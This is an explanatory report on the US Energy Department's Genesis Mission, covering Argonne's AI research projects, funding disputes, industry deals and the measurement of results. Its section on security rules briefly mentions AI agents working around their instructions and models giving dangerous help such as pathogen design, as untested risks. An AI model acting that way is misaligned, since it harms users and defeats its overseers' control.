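ModCon had also prepared a master scope of work that removes the need for DOE's local offices to approve each domestic agreement. All 17 laboratories had agreed on a framework for working together as a "virtual lab".

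This should save time, since a company that wants to work with three laboratories might otherwise negotiate three contracts. But ModCon listed the templates without their ownership terms, so the list does not show who would own a discovery. In April, model teams were still drafting statements of work, and the next steps included turning these into signed agreements.

### Argonne's own projects

Most of Argonne's scientific projects for the mission are at an earlier stage than ModCon's tools. The laboratory describes their aims but gives no measurements, which is unsurprising for work that began within the past year.

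OPAL is an effort by four laboratories to automate biological research. Argonne's part, led by Dion Antonopoulos, connects software that designs proteins with robots that test them, according to Argonne's *Argonne receives DOE funding to advance AI for science*. This is appealing because software can propose proteins much faster than people can make and test them by hand.

Foster's talk also described a similar loop, designed by Arvind Ramanathan and others at Argonne, to find short molecules called peptides that kill bacteria without harming the patient's cells. There are about 10<sup>26</sup> possible peptides of 20 amino acids, far too many to test. One agent would search the medical literature, a second would predict and rank structures, and a third would filter them. Other agents would simulate the remaining candidates on a supercomputer and send the best to a robotic laboratory, whose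 results would guide the next round. Foster presented the loop as a design, with a prototype of the literature agent.

RoSA, led by Nicola Ferrier, is working on a more basic problem: a robot can't help at the bench until it can recognize what the scientist is doing. Her team is collecting data from people at work in laboratories to train models and build a classification of laboratory tasks. The team eventually wants to build a robot assistant that works alongside scientists and makes experiments safer and more efficient, whereas OPAL aims for laboratories that need scientists less.

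In the Materials Discovery Cloud, Subramanian Sankaranarayanan is developing AI to predict how tiny flaws form and change inside a material and affect a device made from it. Argonne compares the idea to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The comparison is still an ambition, since AlphaFold could learn from decades of protein structures in a shared public database and there is no single equivalent for flaws in materials.

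Prometheus is the furthest along of the nuclear projects. In July 2026 it became the first winner of a Phase II award, according to Penn State, a partner in the project. Idaho National Laboratory leads it, and Richard Vilim heads Argonne's part. The team wants to use AI to design, manufacture and operate reactors "with minimal human intervention", and expects to save billions of dollars per gigawatt of capacity.

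Prometheus had demonstrated much less by then. At the April event, its agents searched AmSC's catalog for documents, sent questions to AI models and kept a log of each step. The log could be valuable because regulators will want to know how a team reached a reactor design. The demonstration did not test whether a reactor would be cheaper, which would require building one.

Argonne itself leads another nuclear project. Bethany Dean-Kersten's team will build digital twins, computer models that mirror a real plant, to help commercialize the recycling of used nuclear fuel and secure fuel supplies for advanced reactors. Argonne also lists a project on the mission's own security, in which Bogdan Nicolae will trace threats through the recorded history of a scientific workflow.

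### From 16 teams to nearly 300

ModCon and AmSC worked out many of their problems at hackathons, short events where research teams try to get their work running with the software's developers present. Five seed teams came to the first, on 22 January 2026, and 10 or 11 came to the second, in February. More than 180 people attended the third, in April.

Corley listed several problems that remained after April. Researchers needed a separate account at each computing facility. Staff approved users by hand, which would not work for more than 100 teams, and they also set up storage manually. He wanted these problems fixed before October, when the winners of the mission's open competition would start to arrive.

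The funded teams met at Argonne from 14 to 16 October. Each was to leave with "a strong starting point" for connecting its research to the Platform, according to ALCF's event page. Teams could get help from specialists and use DOE's computers, and ModCon and AmSC would learn which needs the teams had in common. *Mat3ra at the Genesis Mission Hackathon*, which Martynenko (2026) wrote for a materials-software company that took part, lists Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM Research among the industry participants. It does not report how many teams got their workflows running.

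By November, ModCon was describing a single route onto AmSC, with the platform handling identity, data and computing. If that works as described, it removes the worst of the problems on Corley's list. Self-service matters because ModCon cannot give every project the attention it gave the seed teams. Its original $30 million, divided among the mission's 297 projects, would come to about $100,000 each over two years, before paying for any shared software.

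## The dispute over a government-led push

Several of the mission's critics want it to succeed. Representative Deborah Ross of North Carolina, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee's energy subcommittee, welcomed it in December 2025 but attacked the administration's cuts to DOE. The disagreements are mostly about which parts of the work government should do, where the money comes from, what companies get in return for their help, and how to tell whether the mission has worked.

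### Whether government should lead

Gil's case starts with data. AI companies trained their language models largely on text and code, which they could collect in huge amounts. The national laboratories hold decades of measurements from particle accelerators, X-ray sources and nuclear facilities, often in forms that a model can't use. Zhang reported that at a House hearing in December 2025, Gil called data "the heart of the equation" and said that curating it field by field would take AI beyond language and code into physics, chemistry and engineering. ModCon, which Argonne's Rick Stevens directs, is based on the same premise, and one of its four core teams works only on finding datasets and setting standards for them.

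The Protein Data Bank is a good precedent for a government-led push. Brookhaven National Laboratory started the collection of protein structures that became the data bank, and Google DeepMind later trained AlphaFold on it, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* from the Institute for Progress (IFP). IFP is a Washington think tank that supports the mission but wants it to narrow its goals. A company would have had little reason to spend decades gathering structures for its rivals to use. But a company built AlphaFold, so the example is a stronger argument for public data than for public models.

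Gil also cites foreign competition in his argument. He told the House committee that AI can speed up some work by 100 to 10,000 times, and that an adversary who adopted it first would be "1,000x better", not 10 percent better. Liu (2026) reported in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that in April 2026 Gil named China as the competitor that sets the pace.

The thousandfold figure can mislead, because speeding up one step does not speed up the rest. Suppose simulation takes 20 percent of a project's time. If AI makes the simulation 1,000 times faster, the project still needs about 80 percent of its original time, so it finishes only 1.25 times as fast. Even an instant simulation could not double the project's speed unless simulation had taken at least half the time. Gil could fairly answer that the Platform connects models to robotic laboratories and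 data so that AI speeds up many steps at once. That answer depends on the integration working, and it does not justify the thousandfold figure.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a single breakthrough will decide the contest. In a research memo that Liu cites, he wrote that the advantage will go to the country that spreads AI most effectively through research and production, not simply to the one with the best models. That takes skills, infrastructure and ties between universities and companies. On this view, the mission's plan to train tens of thousands of scientists and engineers to use AI could matter more than its largest supercomputer.

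Energy Secretary Chris Wright has compared the mission to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, according to Physics Today's *FYI science policy briefs* (2026). IFP objects that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while Genesis had 26. DOE has since raised the number to 33. The comparison is also weak because no private company was ahead of the government in building an atomic bomb, whereas companies lead in AI.

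According to IFP, companies have more computing power, talent and money for AI than the government, and have built most of the leading scientific models. IFP also points to startups such as Lila Sciences, Periodic Labs and Radical AI, which have raised large sums for robotic laboratories, a field that Argonne, Berkeley and Oak Ridge helped pioneer. The Platform itself depends on companies. One of the main attractions at DOE's July 2026 demonstration was a Model Access Gateway that lets researchers use commercial models, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026).

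The public effort is still useful because DOE's descriptions of the challenges call for many specialized models that companies may have no commercial reason to build. IFP wants DOE to build a new model only where it adds something, for example by drawing on knowledge that only the laboratories have or by being open for anyone to use. DOE took a step in that direction in August 2026 by asking for advice on building open-weight models, which outsiders can download and run themselves (Bennet, 2026, *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*).

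The case for public leadership is therefore strongest for data, large instruments, classified work and problems that no single company owns, such as the electricity grid. It is weakest for general-purpose models, but government still has reason to keep some capacity of its own, because a laboratory that relies entirely on commercial models has to accept whatever prices and terms the companies set later.

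### Where the money comes from

The mission's supporters quote several large sums, and they measure different things:

| Date | Amount | What it consists of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | $320 million | DOE awards, largely to national laboratories, for ModCon, AmSC and AI research |
| July 2026 | About $250 million | DOE's first 278 projects from the open competition |
| July 2026 | More than $5 billion | Commitments from more than 15 federal agencies |
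| October 2026 | $159 million | 12 larger projects from the same competition |
| By November 2026 | $2.5 billion | Computing, access to models and other help from companies |

Adding these figures together would be misleading, because the $5 billion covers research awards and funding opportunities, which may include some of DOE's own spending. It also includes datasets and research facilities, many of which the agencies already had. NASA, for instance, is contributing more than 150 petabytes of space data, and the Department of Veterans Affairs is contributing health records and genomes. The White House did not say how much of the money was new. Dahlkamp (2026), in *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*, interpreted the announcement as part of a wider effort to steer science funding toward AI and individual researchers, and away from institutions such as universities.

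In the competition, DOE offered $293 million for two kinds of award. Phase I pays a small team $500,000 to $750,000, while the standard Phase II award is $6 million to $15 million over three years. The July and October sums total about $409 million, so DOE seems to have gone well beyond its original offer. Even so, it chose only 297 projects from more than 5,000 submissions, or fewer than 6 percent. Wright takes the response as a sign that there is room for more investment, but thousands of teams spent weeks on proposals that DOE did not fund.

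IFP found that most of the money for the early awards came from DOE's regular appropriations. Some came from existing Office of Science research programs, and some from funds that laboratories set aside for research of their own choosing. The main political objection, which Ross raised at the December 2025 hearing, is that the administration's cuts to DOE would damage the mission. She pointed to a proposed 7 percent cut to the Office of Science, the cancellation of billions of dollars in grants, and the firing of "world-class scientists".

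Congress kept the Office of Science at about $8.2 billion for 2026, but the administration's 2027 request asked for a deeper cut. According to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Request Narrative SC Overview*, the request would cut the office's budget by $1.1 billion, or 13 percent, and make AI a primary focus of what remained. The Energy Sciences Coalition, an advocacy group, calculated in an analysis posted by the Association of American Universities that the major research programs would lose $890 million, or 34 percent. Research in basic energy sciences, which includes chemistry and materials, would lose 38 percent.

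The administration also asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum, separate from the Office of Science. This request and the $1.1 billion cut show what the administration would choose if Congress agreed, though their similar size does not prove that one would pay for the other. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) noted that the division for advanced computing would lose only 1 percent. Climate and environmental modeling would lose 76 percent, and the remaining work would focus on AI and Genesis. Late in 2025, Adrian Cho reported that a reorganization of DOE had made scientists fear that the Office of Science would shrink. He quoted one longtime observer as saying, "We can't abandon the rest of science."

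By autumn 2026 there were reports that Gil's office was already diverting research funds to Genesis. Gil disputed them in his November interview with Zhang. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as diversion. If a physics program pays for an AI model of particle collisions, Gil can reasonably say that the money stayed in physics, but a physicist whose work does not use AI has still lost a chance at it. IFP supports the mission but says that some fields lack the data or instruments for AI to help much yet, and that DOE should keep funding them.

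Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, extends the argument beyond DOE. He told Liu that the $293 million competition was "a good thing to do" but that the administration also wanted to cut the National Science Foundation (NSF) by 55 percent, from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion. NSF paid for decades of the research behind today's AI. An NSF spokesperson rightly replied that the foundation's work and DOE's are complementary, but that is also a reason not to cut NSF's budget in half.

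Both chambers of Congress rejected the administration's $1.2 billion request, according to Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026). In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that would cap funding for Genesis work across three DOE offices at about $468 million. The cap would also limit how much DOE could move from other research. Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by late November, and the temporary measure that keeps DOE funding at 2026 levels expires on 11 December.

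Gil says the mission is "limited by funding" and that he has no higher priority than Congress. FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026) reported that he declined early in 2026 to say what the whole mission would cost. Legislators can hardly judge whether $468 million is too little without knowing the total cost. Gil describes the mission as a "decade-long endeavor", but it rests on an executive order that a later president could revoke. The Biden administration's similar plan for DOE, called FASST, never got past the planning stage.

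### What companies and universities get

The 24 organizations that signed agreements with DOE in December 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA. In May 2026 DOE launched a broader Genesis Mission Consortium, which is separate from ModCon. It grew from about 40 members in July to around 70 in November. Members are expected to contribute computing, technical help or AI tokens, the units in which companies bill for model use. In return they get access to DOE's data, expertise and infrastructure.

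Microsoft, for example, pledged $60 million, of which about $40 million is credit for its cloud and AI services over three years and $20 million is for engineering and help with adoption, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). Credits help research groups that could not otherwise afford the service. But they cost a company less than their list price, and they encourage scientists to build their work around a product that someone will have to pay for when the credits run out. The same caution applies to the $2.5 billion total, which is about five times what the Senate draft would allow the mission in a year.

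IFP worries that DOE could end up simply handing money, data and expertise to industry. It recommends that DOE hire full-time staff who know how to negotiate partnerships, and build systems that let partners share a project without seeing each other's sensitive data. Ownership is the hardest part for outsiders to judge. The public descriptions of ModCon's template agreements leave it out, so outsiders can't check whether the terms are fair to taxpayers.

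Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects, compared with 87 for national laboratories, 19 for companies and four for nonprofits, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Companies are more often partners than leaders, and 157 take part, slightly more than the 142 universities. In October the department added $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship program, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026).

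Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, says the Platform "levels the playing field" because every funded team gets the same models and tools through a single login. That is a real gain for a small university group, which would otherwise have to negotiate with each company and laboratory separately. But on its public site, DOE promises to open only "parts" of the Platform to other qualified researchers and companies, so the thousands of applicants who did not win funding have no assurance of comparable access. The university computing centers raised a similar concern about Argonne's planned supercomputing center.

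### Rules on security, but not on what models can do

The order has rules on cybersecurity, classified information and user vetting, but it does not require anyone to test the mission's models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a user make a pathogen, or for unintended behavior, such as an agent working around its instructions.

DOE has answered questions about risk mostly by discussing security. Gil said in early 2026 that the mission had used red teams and blue teams "from day one", with powerful AI systems attacking and defending its own network. March slides from the Department of Energy (2026) describe a group of experts from across the department working on cybersecurity and user vetting. DOE's *Infrastructure Team Fact Sheet* also describes plans to protect models and data at different levels of classification.

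These measures are necessary, but they guard against unauthorized users of the Platform. An approved user could still get dangerous help from a model, and an agent can do harm by mistake. ModCon's safety software addresses these risks more directly because it examines the models themselves, though its findings are only advisory.

A testing rule limited to biology, weapons and agents that control equipment would leave most teams alone. There is a reasonable case against a blanket rule, because many of the mission's models are narrow, and checking whether a model of an accelerator beam can design a virus would waste time. But that argument does not cover the whole program, since the July list of challenges includes predicting how living systems behave and using AI agents to speed up the design of conventional and nuclear weapon components. DOE is unusually well placed to carry out the limited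 rule because its nuclear security agency employs people who are cleared to judge whether an answer gives away a weapons secret.

DOE's change of vocabulary makes this harder to discuss. When it announced the first projects on 22 July 2026, DOE still referred to AI, but by 8 October it was using "Super Intelligence", or SI, for much the same work. In AI research, superintelligence usually means a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, but DOE applies the term to software that designs microchips or maps underground heat. DOE's page *The Genesis Mission Platform* describes the whole Platform as an "SI-driven discovery system".

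The new name did not mark a technical change. MOAT-Core, the accelerator project, grew out of a team that described its work as AI in the spring. Gil himself had complained early in the year that discussion of the mission was "overly centric on the AI" and lost sight of the science, and the new label can only make that worse. A program building superintelligence would also need far stricter safety controls than one that speeds up simulations, and DOE now uses one term for both.

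### Whether it is working

DOE showed the Platform at a summit in Washington on 22 July 2026, a month before the order's August deadline for a first working version. Spears told the audience, "We have a platform with a capital 'P' here today." The demonstration was delayed several times that day and was a recorded video, which disappointed some attendees.

DOE is not known to have formally declared an initial operating capability by the August date, though the July event probably satisfied the order's loose wording. A recording is weak evidence that a system works for outsiders, but there is better evidence from actual use. Researchers at 12 laboratories had access to Argonne's inference service by June, and funded teams began connecting their projects in October. The full loop from model to robotic laboratory and back has not yet been shown to work on an important problem.

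DOE is not known to have published the first annual report to the President, which was due on 24 November, and it was not required to publish it. That day it released a fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), whose headline figures are 297 projects, 369 institutions, $2.5 billion from partners and one new supercomputer. These figures show that DOE organized a large program quickly, but they are not the "measurable scientific results" that the order calls for in the annual report. The fact sheet says that one featured project, GridFM 2.0 at Brookhaven, will simulate up to a billion electricity-grid scenarios in 24 hours. It would be unfair to expect much more from teams that DOE chose between July and October.

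The mission's larger goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade, which would take growth of about 7 percent a year. Gil has said that the national laboratories will try to do it in half the time, which would take about 15 percent a year. But the administration has not settled on what should double. DOE speaks of productivity, which normally means output for a given amount of money or labor. The White House has promised to double "R&D output", which a country could do by spending twice as much, without any gain in productivity.

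When House members asked how he would judge success, Gil listed computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, the ability of AI models to solve problems, and whether scientists adopt them. Only problem-solving ability comes close to measuring scientific progress, since the others could all double without any increase in discoveries. Counting papers or patents would be worse, because AI makes both easier to write, so their number could rise without any gain in knowledge.

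Targets for particular fields are more promising. DOE wants AI to at least double the speed of nuclear projects and cut reactors' operating costs by more than half. It also wants AI to make electricity grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improve the grid's cost and reliability by at least 10 percent. The cost and reliability targets matter most, since faster decisions alone may not lower customers' bills. IFP wants Congress to require targets of this kind in return for more money, which seems fair.

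DOE could also measure the effect of AI on research more directly. It could record how long each team takes to get from a question to a confirmed result, what that costs and how often the result holds up, then repeat the measurement after the team adopts the Platform. Comparing these teams with similar ones that narrowly missed an award would help separate the mission's effect from that of general progress in AI. DOE has little time left to collect the baseline measurements, because the funded teams are already changing how they work. The first large projects last three years, so their final results should arrive in 2029, about a year before the laboratories' deadline for doubling.
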